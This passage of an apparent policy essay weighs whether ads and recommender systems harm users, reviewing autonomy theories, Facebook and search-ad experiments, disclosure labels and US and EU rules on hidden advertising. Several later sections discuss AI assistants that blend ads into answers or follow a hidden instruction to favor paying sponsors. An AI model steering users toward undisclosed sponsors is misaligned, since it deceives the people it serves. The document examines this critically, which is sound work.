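Arrington's defense of advertising uses a different idea, from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A desire is a person's own if, on reflection, she wants to have it. A kleptomaniac's desire to steal is not his own in this sense if he wishes he didn't have it. Arrington imagines that a commercial for the hair dye Grecian Formula 16 makes him suddenly want to look young. He accepts the desire, so it is his, even though an advertisement caused it. He thinks the same is true of most desires that advertising creates, and his main evidence is that people buy the same products again without regret.

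Arrington also denies that advertisers usually control people. By his definition, controlling someone means intending to bring about every missing condition for that person's action, but an advertiser normally relies on a desire the consumer already has, such as a desire for youth or adventure. He grants that advertising sometimes produces compulsive buying, but concludes "tentatively in favor of the advertisers".

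Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), replied that accepting a desire isn't enough to make it autonomous. Most people also want not to be manipulated without their knowledge, and a desire created that way conflicts with this wish even if they like the product. He thinks Arrington's definition of control is too narrow, because an evil genius who uses mind control to make someone dance a jig still controls that person even if the method relies on a desire the person already had.

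Crisp objects to only some advertising. If he sees an ad for a clothing sale and buys a jacket because he likes its color and material, he has made the decision himself. He contrasts this with a New Jersey cinema that reportedly flashed ice cream ads too briefly for anyone to notice. In his view, customers who bought ice cream as a result had made no real decision.

Arrington's evidence from repeat purchases is weak for the same reason that session length is weak evidence. A viewer who returns to the streams every night may approve of her taste for them, or she may be unable to stop watching. Richard Lippke adds that advertising can teach people to approve of the desires it creates by promoting a way of life built around buying things. In that case, the viewer's approval is also partly a product of the advertising.

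But Crisp's objection may go too far, because people would sometimes be happy for someone to manipulate them. One example in this literature is a benevolent neuroscientist who helps a person keep her resolution to drink more tea. Aylsworth therefore adopts the philosopher John Christman's test of whether she resisted the process that gave her the desire, or would have resisted it if she had paid attention. Her response counts only if she is thinking at least minimally rationally and without inhibition.

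To apply this test to the gambling streams, someone would tell the woman that a casino had paid for months of promotion and that the players she saw were unusually lucky. She might be angry, or she might be glad to have found the streams anyway. Either answer is valid under the test. Its weakness is that nobody normally asks her, so a company has to guess what she would say.

### Asking users which changes they want

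Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders ask users about their meta-preferences, meaning what they want to like as opposed to what they already like. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that protected his present tastes would hide every mushroom recipe and leave him with a dislike he doesn't want.

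Ashton and Franklin criticize both the "safe shifts" penalty and path-specific objectives because neither checks whether the user welcomes a change. They propose that a recommender that can predict how an item would change someone should ask for her consent before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about content in advance. The system could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If it infers that someone loves 1970s musicals, she can confirm this or tell it to ignore the evidence.

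Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could also change what people want to like, and then change their preferences with their full consent. They think these wishes are harder to change than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant, for example, may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy. But they leave open how easily a recommender could change such wishes.

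It is also unclear when an app should ask a viewer what she wants. A single gambling stream probably changes her very little, so she could reasonably agree to each of a hundred streams and still object to their combined effect on her. The app could instead ask her at the start which tastes she wants to develop, and follow her answer until she deliberately changes it. That would protect her from gradual influence, but it would also hold her to an old answer that she may have outgrown for good reasons.

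### From gambling to classical music

To apply the tests to the viewer's case, suppose she now watches the streams for two hours a night and loses $100 a month betting. She thinks the games pay out more than they do. Before the promotion began, she would have objected to it.

Now suppose a record label had paid for the same months of promotion, and the app had hidden this payment too. This time it showed her classical music, which she had always found dull. She would have objected to this promotion just as strongly, but now she loves the music, listens for two hours a night and spends $100 a month on concerts.

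| Test | Gambling streams | Classical music |
|---|---|---|
| Present choices | In her interests | In her interests |
| Earlier preferences | Against her interests | Against her interests |
| Later preferences | In her interests | In her interests |
| Approval both before and after | Fails | Fails |
| Informed preferences | Probably against her interests | Probably in her interests |
| Well-being, whatever she prefers | Probably against her interests | Probably in her interests |
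| Was the influence hidden? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it exploit a weakness? | Probably | Probably not |
| Would she accept how the want arose? | Depends on her | Depends on her |

The first four tests must treat the two cases alike because they use only her rankings, which are the same in both. The eight objectives also treat the cases alike unless the designers choose a different privileged outlook for each. A test of hiddenness gives the same result for both because the app concealed the payment each time.

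The tests that separate the cases depend on other facts, such as her false belief about the odds and the money she loses, and those facts could easily be different. If she knew the odds, never bet, and watched the streams with friends, most of the case against the streams would disappear. If she spent her rent on concert tickets, the well-being test would count against the music. The app may also seem to have done her a favor with the music partly because classical music is prestigious, but prestige is not evidence that the music is better for her.

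### Three objections

Hayek's reply to Galbraith, that a want can be important even if it has an outside cause, also applies to recommenders. Arrington adds that he hasn't always liked Satie's music, but his desire for it was truly his own from the moment he first had it. This is a good objection to judging influence only by a user's earlier preferences. It doesn't affect tests of whether the influence relied on a false belief or whether the person would accept how it worked, since many outside causes pass those tests.

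Another objection is that a platform that acts on a theory of its users' interests will start overriding their choices. This is a real danger, particularly with tests of well-being, because the company may be wrong about what is good for someone or may find a theory that suits its profits. But the company can refuse the casino's money without overriding the woman's choice, since she can still search for the streams. It would be overriding her choice if it hid them from her search results because it preferred her old tastes.

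Influence is harder to judge when users ask a system to restrict them. In one example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it overrides one of her requests. The restriction was at least her own idea, whereas the casino's viewer did not ask for the promotion.

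People also seek out persuasion and enjoy it, as when they hire personal trainers to push them. Theodore Levitt, a business professor whom Arrington cites, argued that cosmetics buyers want hope and adventure as well as lotions and powders, and that plain descriptions would please them less. This is a strong reason not to treat all persuasion as an attack, but it supports persuasion only when people know roughly what they are getting. Someone who asks a trainer to push her hasn't agreed to let the trainer secretly take money to push a particular diet pill.

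### Where most tests agree

No test here settles every case, but several conclusions hold on most of them.

A user's satisfaction after a change is not enough to show that the change served her. Her later approval would be decisive only under the standards of present choices, later preferences or final reward, and all three are flawed because they favor any influence that makes people like its results.

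The clearest harm is a change that the person objected to beforehand and regrets afterward, as when a viewer can't stop watching and wishes she could. Her clicks are the only evidence in favor of the change. It goes against her earlier, later and informed preferences, and she is unlikely to accept how it came about.

A change that depends on a false belief is nearly as clear a case. If she would stop watching once she learned the odds, the streams fail the test of informed preferences and probably the tests of well-being and process. She may still approve of them if asked, but only because she doesn't know the odds.

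A change is probably harmless if the user welcomed it in advance, understood who was promoting it, and still likes the result when she knows the facts. If she asks an app to introduce her to opera and comes to love it, the change passes almost every test.

In the hardest cases, a person objected to the change beforehand, is content with it afterward, and has no important false beliefs. The tests then give different results because some rely on her earlier judgment and others on her later one, and better data about her preferences would not settle which should count. A company can still find out whether she knew about the payment, how much money and sleep she loses to the habit, and whether she minds how it began.

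## Whether advertising leaves users worse off

To test whether ads leave people worse off, researchers need a group who see ads, a similar group who don't, and a measure of how well off each group is. Platforms rarely create the second group because they lose revenue on everyone in it, but Facebook has kept one since 2013.

### Nine years without ads

Facebook randomly assigns 0.5% of its users to see no ads in their newsfeed and doesn't tell them. They stay in the group for as long as they use the site, though they may still see a few ads elsewhere, such as desktop banners. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) compared this group with other users.

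In March and April 2022, the researchers surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries, about a quarter of them from the group without ads. Each person could accept or refuse a random sum between $5 and $100 to deactivate their Facebook account for a month. Some of those who accepted would later be paid if they stayed off Facebook, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

The answers measure willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give something up. One person's answer reveals little, but people refuse low offers more often than high ones, so the researchers could fit a curve to each group's answers:

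chance of refusing = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ln(offer)))

The median willingness to accept is the offer that half the group would refuse, which works out as e^(−a/b). Slides by Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also give the results for separate regions:

| | Without ads | With ads | Difference with ads (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 countries | $31.95 | $31.04 | −$0.90 (−$3.06 to $1.25) |
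| United States | $52.90 | $48.53 | −$4.38 (−$12.82 to $4.07) |
| Seven European countries | $32.95 | $32.23 | −$0.73 (−$4.06 to $2.60) |
| United Kingdom | $33.57 | $32.98 | −$0.59 (−$4.85 to $3.66) |
| Mexico | $14.95 | $15.10 | $0.15 (−$2.26 to $2.57) |

The overall difference of 90 cents could easily be due to chance. The smallest difference the study had an 80% chance of detecting was $3.18 a month, or about 10% of what Facebook was worth to the median user. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that ads either bother people fairly little or bring benefits, such as helping people find products, that make up for the bother.

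A loss too small for the study to detect could still be large compared with ad revenue. Facebook's average revenue per user in early 2022 was, by coincidence, also $3.18 a month worldwide. It was $16.10 in the US and Canada, where the American results are consistent with ads leaving the median user anywhere from $12.82 a month worse off to slightly better off.

Users who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than users who didn't, but valued it about as much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the ads may have sent people to other sites or displaced posts that would have held their attention longer. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and reflective selves could also explain the result if ads mostly cut short the scrolling that people do after they have had enough. The experiment didn't test that explanation.

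### Who answered, and who asked

Brynjolfsson and colleagues report in an online appendix that, among users who saw the invitation, only 3.7% of those with ads and 4.7% of those without ads answered the question about the offer. They gave more weight to underrepresented groups, based on traits such as age, gender and number of friends. But weighting can't correct for traits that Facebook doesn't record, such as a dislike of ads. People who dislike ads may have learned to scroll past anything that looks like one, including the invitation, which appeared at the top of the newsfeed.

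Before showing people an offer, the survey also asked whether they would leave Facebook for a month for money. Those who said no could drop out at that point, so the study probably missed some of the people who value Facebook most. This matters less for the comparison between the two groups if it happened about equally in both.

Another possible problem is that people who can't stand ads may have left Facebook years earlier. There is little sign of this, because users with ads had been members slightly longer on average than users without them.

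The researchers eventually emailed 381 of the people who had accepted an offer. Only 170 agreed to go ahead, and 113 stayed away for the full month. Some emails may have landed in spam folders, and some people may have found that they wanted more money than they had thought.

Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, which owns Facebook, and had a financial interest in the company. A fifth had worked there during the research, and the other two had received unrestricted gifts from Meta. No ethics board reviewed the study. The researchers registered the 2022 survey in advance, and the result holds with and without weighting. But outsiders can't repeat the experiment, because Meta controls the group without ads.

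### What willingness to accept leaves out

Suppose an ad on Facebook persuades a woman to buy a $60 jacket, and she later decides it is worth only $30 to her, so she has lost $30. If someone then asks how much money she would want in exchange for leaving Facebook for a month, she thinks about her friends' posts and her groups, and names the same amount as she would have before buying the jacket. The loss would change her answer only if she expected to make more such purchases and blamed Facebook for them.

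The offer also covers only the coming month. If nine years of ads have left someone with debts or expensive tastes, a month away from Facebook won't remove them, so they don't make leaving more attractive. The ads may even raise the payment she would want for leaving. If she has learned to love shopping, she may enjoy a feed full of shops more than she once would have, and that added enjoyment counts as a benefit of Facebook. The study values Facebook by each group's present preferences, so it can't detect whether ads changed those preferences. The test that let book buyers keep their book or take a dollar has the same limit.

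The median is also a poor measure of harm to a minority. Suppose gambling ads cost 2% of users $500 a month each. The average loss across all users would be $10 a month, but the median would hardly change, even if all of those gamblers blamed Facebook for their losses.

Willingness to accept has further weaknesses as a measure of welfare. It depends on how much money people have, so a lower figure in Mexico than in the US doesn't show that Mexicans enjoy Facebook less. It can also make a compulsive habit look like a benefit, because someone who can't stop scrolling may demand a high price to give it up. Estimates for American users also vary with the method and the sample. This study's figure was $49 a month, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier ones of $48, $64 and $100. Comparing two randomly assigned groups avoids much of this trouble because errors that affect both groups equally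 cancel out, but a hidden change in tastes would still distort the comparison, since ads would cause it in only one group.

### Removing ads for one person

The experiment removed ads for 0.5% of users while other users still saw them. The other users' ads paid for the site, so the 0.5% could use Facebook without ads or a fee. If Facebook removed everyone's ads, it would have to charge users or find money elsewhere.

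Advertising could also affect prices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that when digital ads became less effective, some American markets became more concentrated and prices rose. Advertising may therefore have a hidden benefit, which is to keep markets competitive and prices lower. It could also have hidden harms, because a user who sees no ads still pays whatever advertising adds to the price of a snack, and may still want the jacket her neighbor bought because of an ad.

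Users who saw no ads still used a recommender built for a company funded by advertising. The experiment therefore measures the effect of seeing ads, but not any effect of the business model on the rest of the feed.

### Fewer ads, or more of them

In other experiments, researchers have changed the number of ads and watched what people did. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, studied 3.3 million users of an American search engine. For two months, one group saw the usual ads, while for the other the engine moved about 17% of the ads in the middle of the page to a less visible place at the side, according to Kinni (2024), in *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads*.

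The group with the usual ads made 2.47% more searches, and the difference persisted after the experiment ended. It was larger among people who had earlier searched for a rival engine, though they could easily have left if the ads annoyed them. Sahni and Zhang think the ads helped people find new websites, which rank low in ordinary results because few other sites link to them yet. The newest tenth of websites got 10% more traffic with the usual ads.

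The main objection is that people may also search more when they can't find what they want. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*, Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) varied the number of ads shown to more than five million users of an Android app store in Asia. For 66 days, different groups saw between one and six sponsored apps above their search results. Compared with one ad, more ads raised revenue by up to 43% and searches by up to 3%, but people installed up to 5% fewer apps and daily engagement fell by up to 2.2%. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan therefore suspect that the extra searches came from people who had trouble finding a suitable app.

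Sahni and Zhang's users came back for more separate sessions as well as searching more, which strengthens the case for their reading. In the app store experiment, people came back less. Both results may be right, because Sahni and Zhang moved a few ads to the side, while the app store experiment filled most of the first page with ads. Neither experiment measured how satisfied people were with what they found.

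In searches where people seldom installed the advertised app, extra ad slots reduced installs without raising the app store's revenue. The researchers then let software choose the number of ads for each search based on recent results. This approach earned the store about as much as always showing five ads, with about 3% more installs.

Experiments in online shops have also had mixed results. Moshary (2025), in *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?*, studied a shop that blocked all search ads for 3% of its visitors. The ads reduced the total number of purchases, but the shop earned more from them than it lost in commissions. In an eight-day experiment with about 1.2 million users of the Indian shop Flipkart, ads made up between 16% and 26% of search results. According to Columbia Business School, the researchers concluded that such ads can raise revenue without affecting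 shoppers' experience. Every group in the Flipkart experiment saw some ads, so it didn't test what happens without them, and eight days may be too short for people to give up on a shop. Fewer purchases don't always leave shoppers worse off, since some may have saved their money.

### What the ads offer

*Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2022) examined the products that ads sell, rather than clicks or visits. The researchers asked 487 Americans to browse websites that often show ads based on browsing history, and to copy the links from ads for physical products. For each of the 1,169 advertised products, assistants found a competing product in Google's unpaid results. About a week later, participants rated the products from their own ads, the competing products and random products from other people's ads.

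The advertised products more often came from sellers with an F, the lowest grade from the Better Business Bureau, which rates American companies. The competing products cost about 10% less on average. In a second study with 493 people, advertised products cost 25% more than those from the search results, according to slides by Jiang, who discussed the research at a conference. These comparisons involve similar products rather than identical ones, and participants in the first study expected the advertised products to be slightly better.

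About half of the products in the first study were on sale from several sellers, which allowed a fairer comparison. The ad's price was 7.75% below the average on the first page of search results, but 7.9% above the lowest price there. If the average seller charged $100 for a kettle, the ad would typically offer it for about $92, and the cheapest seller would charge about $85. Someone who followed the ad would therefore pay less than someone who bought from a random seller on that page, but more than someone who checked the whole page.

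Participants found advertised products more relevant than random ones and about as relevant as competing ones, but not very relevant overall. In the second study, Schnadower Mustri and colleagues (2023) found that the ads were relevant because people had already searched for the product. Such an ad reminds people of a product they already know about, so it saves them less effort than an ad that introduces a new one. The researchers also estimated consumer surplus from people's stated intentions to buy. It was lowest for random products and slightly higher for search results than for ads, once they accounted for seller quality.

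The main objection to the studies is that nobody bought anything, and that an ad may not replace a search result. Without the ad, a person might have bought nothing or never learned that the product existed. The ads did introduce people to smaller and less familiar sellers. The studies also covered only ads on websites viewed in Chrome on a computer, and Schnadower Mustri and colleagues (2024) warn that the results may not apply to social media, mobile ads or shops like Amazon.

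These results are consistent with the Facebook experiment. An ad may offer a worse deal than a careful search would find and still do the typical user very little harm, because she ignores nearly all the ads she sees.

### Whole countries

Ads can affect people who never see them, for example by making their neighbors buy a bigger car. *Advertising as a Major Source of Human Dissatisfaction* (Michel, Sovinsky and colleagues, 2019) looked for effects across whole countries. It combined each country's total spending on advertising with surveys of about 900,000 people in 27 European countries from 1980 to 2011. The surveys asked people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 1 to 4.

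When a country's advertising increased, its people tended to report lower satisfaction over the next few years. Michel and colleagues estimate that doubling advertising would lower satisfaction by 3%, or 0.09 points, about a quarter of the effect of being unemployed. (They scaled up the effect of a 1% increase. For a full doubling, their regression gives a fall closer to 0.07 points.)

Michel and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between countries, changes that affected every country in the same year, income, and unemployment. They also looked for evidence that low satisfaction came before high advertising and found none. But advertising was not assigned at random, so something else that changes within a country, such as growing consumer debt or a shift in what businesses sell, could raise advertising and lower satisfaction. The researchers acknowledge that "strict causal interpretations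 are not possible".

The study's advertising data also vary only by country and year, which leaves fewer than 900 combinations to compare, however many people answered the survey. When the researchers separated five kinds of advertising, only newspaper and magazine advertising had a large and significant negative relationship with satisfaction. Television, radio and cinema advertising did not, and internet advertising was not one of the five. The study is therefore a reason to look for effects on whole societies, but weak evidence about ads in feeds.

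### Time that people want back

Advertising could also harm people by paying platforms to hold their attention. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) describes a 2020 experiment that measured how much of their social media use about 2,000 American adults would rather do without. The researchers paid some randomly chosen participants to use social media less for a limited time, and gave some participants a way to limit their own future use.

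People who had been paid to use social media less continued to use it less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly a habit. People who could set limits on their use also used it substantially less. This suggests a problem with self-control, because someone in full control would have no reason to set limits. Using a mathematical model of both effects, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The researchers' policy brief, published by the Hamilton Project in June 2026, gives the figure as about one-third.

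The 31% estimate depends on that model and on the assumption that the limits people choose in advance reflect what they really want, which gives their considered preferences priority over their impulses. The study also didn't vary advertising, and subscription services can be hard to stop using too, so the result doesn't show how much unwanted use would disappear if platforms earned money another way.

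This makes the Facebook valuations harder to interpret. People who would rather avoid a third of their use may still refuse $31 to give up all of it, because they would also lose the part they value. The researchers also found that people pay too little attention to how habits form and are partly unaware of their lack of self-control, so they may misjudge what a month away from Facebook is worth to them.

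### A study that could settle it

A better study would, like Facebook's, hide ads from a random group of users. It would also hide ads from everyone in some randomly chosen towns. Comparing how people in those towns fared with how the scattered users without ads fared would show how much one person's ads affect other people. The study still could not show what would happen if a platform lost all its advertising revenue.

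Participants, both with and without ads, would agree to share their bank and card records so that the researchers could see their purchases from any seller. If ads lead someone to buy a $60 jacket, the harm depends on whether she would otherwise have bought a better one, bought something else or saved the money.

A year later, the researchers would show each person in both groups a random sample of her purchases, along with what each one cost and what else she could have bought at the time. They would ask whether she would make the same choice again and, if not, how much lower the price would have had to be for her to do so. They would also ask what she now thinks of her overall spending and screen time, since a person can be happy with every purchase and still wish she had bought less.

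The researchers would have to decide in advance whose judgment counts, because people can reach opposite conclusions before and after their tastes change. One option is to ask everyone at the start what they would like to spend more and less on. A change would then count as harmful only if it goes against those wishes and the person, knowing the facts, regrets it a year later. That standard would miss some harms, but nobody could choose it to suit the results. The researchers would also commit to reporting both the average loss and the losses of the worst-off 5%, because a median can hide the ruin of a few gamblers.

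To check whether users' tastes have changed, they could show both groups the same ad-free feed for the last month and compare what each group buys. Showing both groups the same feed would also have helped after the video platform's sleep campaign.

The study would have to be very large. With the Facebook survey's method, reliably detecting a loss of $1 a month instead of $3.18 would take about ten times as many people, or more than half a million. Spending varies widely from month to month, so using the bank records might require even more people. Those who agree to share such records may also be unusually careful with money, and ads may affect them less than most people.

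## Labels, user controls and legal rules

Companies and lawmakers already use several remedies, each of which works on only some kinds of influence. A label can correct a false belief about who is behind a message, but it doesn't change the order of the feed. Changing the ranking can undo steering without giving users any information about the products.

### Do people notice labels?

Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested labels on native advertising, meaning ads that look like the articles or posts around them. In *Going Native* (2016), they showed 242 adults an online news story that was really an ad, and varied the wording and position of its label. Only 17 people, or 7%, recognized it as advertising. Readers were about seven times as likely to recognize it if the label said "advertising" or "sponsored content" as when it used vaguer phrases like "brand voice". A second experiment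 tracked the eye movements of 60 readers. Of those with a label in the middle of the story, 90% looked at it, compared with 60% for a label at the bottom and 40% for one at the top.

In *Reducing Native Advertising Deception* (2019), Michelle Amazeen and Wojdynski found that fewer than one in ten of 738 American adults recognized a labeled ad. Publishers could help more readers recognize ads by moving the label and using a plainer word, though most might still miss them. AI assistants may make ads harder to recognize. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people had trouble spotting ads that a language model had blended into its answer.

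### When people notice and still follow the ad

Labels have some effect on people who understand them. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) combined dozens of experiments and found that, on average, disclosure made people more likely to recognize advertising and slightly less favorable toward the brand.

A label can make an ad more effective. Navdeep Sahni and Harikesh Nair's *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal?* (2020) describes an experiment on about 200,000 users of a restaurant-search app in 13 Asian cities. Some users saw a restaurant's listing labeled as an ad, while others saw the same listing without the label. The label increased calls to the restaurant by 77%. The effect was larger for people searching away from their usual city, who knew less about the restaurants.

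These users may have been reasoning well. Better-rated restaurants advertised more, so the label carried some information about quality, as Nelson's theory of advertising predicts. A label can therefore make an ad more effective without working against the user's interests. It would work against them if sponsorship were unrelated to quality, as in the earlier book experiment. In that experiment, a warning and labels on a persuasive chatbot had no clear effect on how many people chose sponsored books.

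Disclosure can also change how the seller behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimate was too high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and $24 if it was disclosed. People discounted the advice when they knew about the incentive, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. One explanation is that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning. The book-selling assistants also gave more balanced descriptions when they had to hide that they were selling, though that explanation doesn't apply to them.

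An ad label doesn't give the user information about the options she didn't see. Even if she knows that a casino paid for the stream at the top of her screen, she still has to scroll past it to find a documentary.

### Feeds without profiling

A feed that ignores a user's past behavior, such as a list of her friends' newest posts, can't learn which items will change her tastes. Such a feed removes the recommender's incentive to steer her preferences, though it can't prevent them from shifting.

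In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues randomly assigned more than 40,000 Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed or the usual one for three months around the 2020 American election. Those with Facebook's chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the site. They saw less uncivil content, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

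The drop in time spent suggests what such a feed would cost a company that sells ads by the view. It doesn't show that users were better off, since they may have been bored. The study also measured political attitudes rather than tastes in products or entertainment, and three months may be too short to reverse a habit that took years to form.

### Ranking by what users say they value

A platform can keep personalizing its feed but rely less on clicks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they showed 806 Twitter users tweets from their personalized feeds and from chronological ones, and asked which they wanted to see. Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the algorithm's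 political tweets to the chronological ones.

The researchers then reordered the tweets by users' answers. The new lists contained less anger and less hostility toward the other side, but they may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Nobody used these lists for a week or a month, so the study can't show how much use or revenue Twitter would have lost.

This approach serves what Kleinberg and colleagues call the reflective self. It protects users less well against preference shifts they have come to approve of, because their answers then reflect their new tastes. The training penalties described earlier are meant to address that problem, but they have been tested only in simulation. People who use an AI assistant can tell it directly what they value, for example by asking for a neutral table of options and the cheapest acceptable one.

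### Paying to avoid ads

Some users will pay for a subscription that removes ads. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018) varied the number of ads that almost 35 million listeners heard on the Pandora music service over 21 months. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2%, and more ads led more people to buy the ad-free version. The effect on listening was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have shown.

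Meta began selling ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram in the European Union in 2023, at €9.99 a month on the web. A year later, it cut the price to €5.99 a month. In the Facebook experiment described earlier, ads reduced the service's value to the median user in seven European countries by at most about $4 a month, and perhaps not at all. Few such users would gain from subscribing at €5.99 unless they also cared about how Meta used their data.

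*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) is a large-scale analysis of the ads ChatGPT shows on its free and low-cost plans. The people who see these ads are therefore mostly those who can't or won't pay more. An ad-free subscription to a service also doesn't remove its recommender, so a subscriber may still get recommendations for the company's own products or find it hard to stop scrolling.

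### Keeping the seller away from the answer

Xu and colleagues propose inserting ads only into a finished answer. This addresses belief changes caused by slanted wording, because the sponsor can't affect how the assistant describes the alternatives. Advertisers also never see what the user asked.

Users seem to care about trust and objectivity. In one small survey, more than a third of the written comments raised these issues, including worries about hidden ads. One person called the resulting unconscious bias "very scary".

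The auction runs fast enough to be practical. In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 possible positions, it took about 1.25 seconds on an ordinary laptop. Xu and colleagues did not measure what people chose or how much revenue a company would give up. The separation also depends on the company's honesty, because a hidden instruction to favor hotels that advertise would influence the answer before the auction began.

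### American law and hidden advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Its 2015 policy statement applies this standard to ads that look like other content. The FTC (2015) explained that knowing something is an ad affects how much weight people give it, or whether they read it at all. The law firm Loeb & Loeb summarizes the test in *FTC Issues Enforcement Statement, Business Guide on Native Advertising* (2015) as whether an ad leads people to believe that it is impartial or comes from someone other than the advertiser.

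The same principle covers a streamer paid by a casino. Di Giacomo, in *FTC Rules on Native Ads, Endorsements and Reviews for Sellers*, lists two measures that accompany the 2015 policy: guides on paid endorsements, which the FTC revised in 2023, and a rule against fake reviews, in effect since October 2024. The principle should also cover an AI assistant that praises a hotel because the hotel paid, though the 2015 policy predates such assistants.

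In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on AI systems. The FTC (2026) presented it as a response to companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons, and criticized a Colorado law that it said encourages this. But according to a law-firm analysis by Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC's reasoning covers "undisclosed ideological or other objectives" that conflict with what users expect. Earning commissions from airlines could be such an objective.

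The FTC's summary, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), says truthful statements about a model's aims may avert deception if they make clear that the company puts other objectives ahead of the user's. Inside Privacy adds that the company can't bury these statements in its terms of service. An assistant would probably comply with the proposal if it prominently disclosed its sponsors, even if it then persuaded people to buy from them.

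Supporters of strong consumer protection and people who distrust the agency have both criticized the proposal. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government is not allowed to make itself the arbiter of truth. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court decisions that protect speech in new media. He compares it to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit sugary-food ads on children's television, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers. These objections are much weaker against a rule on paid recommendations, because a regulator can check whether a recommendation was paid for without deciding which answer is true.

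Other US inquiries in 2026 touched on chatbots and advertising but produced no rule on paid answers. In June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including its advertising and user engagement, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). TechSpot's *Senators urge FTC to investigate whether Amazon and Walmart chatbots obscure* (2026) reports that senators asked the FTC in September to investigate whether the two companies' shopping chatbots obscure which products are made in the US. The FTC's October subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

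### European law in force

The European Union has more specific rules. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms, and these articles bear most directly on recommenders:

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 25 | No interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair free and informed decisions |
| 26 | Labels on ads that say who paid and why this user sees them; no targeting by profiles that use sensitive data, such as health or religion |
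| 27 | A plain explanation of how the recommender ranks items, and of any options to change it |
| 28 | Protection of minors, including no ads targeted at them by profiling |
| 38 | On the largest services, at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to make the feed without profiling the default, and a company can make that feed tiresome to use. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled that Meta had broken the act because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. Meta said it would appeal.

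The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive applies to every business that sells to consumers. It bans misleading and aggressive practices, and a later addition bans search results that conceal a payment for a higher ranking. But its preamble allows ordinary marketing that changes how people see a product, if they can still make an informed decision.

The AI Act, whose bans began to apply in February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to decide, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Under recital 29, common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The act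 therefore does not prohibit an assistant from persuading someone to choose a novel that doesn't suit them, but it might prohibit one from using deception to push a desperate person into a ruinous loan.

### ChatGPT and the strictest duties

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under the DSA's strictest duties. These duties apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so OpenAI was still preparing for them in early December 2026.

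ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) rests on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that OpenAI will have to include advertising in its risk assessment and publish a searchable record of its ads. Approved researchers will be able to request data to study those risks, which could help outsiders check OpenAI's promise that advertisers don't influence answers. It is less clear how far these duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web.

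Articles 25 to 28 of the DSA apply only to online platforms, and the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine. The DSA may therefore require OpenAI to assess risks and keep an ad archive without requiring it to label ads. The 2005 directive against hidden advertising would still apply.

### The Digital Fairness Act

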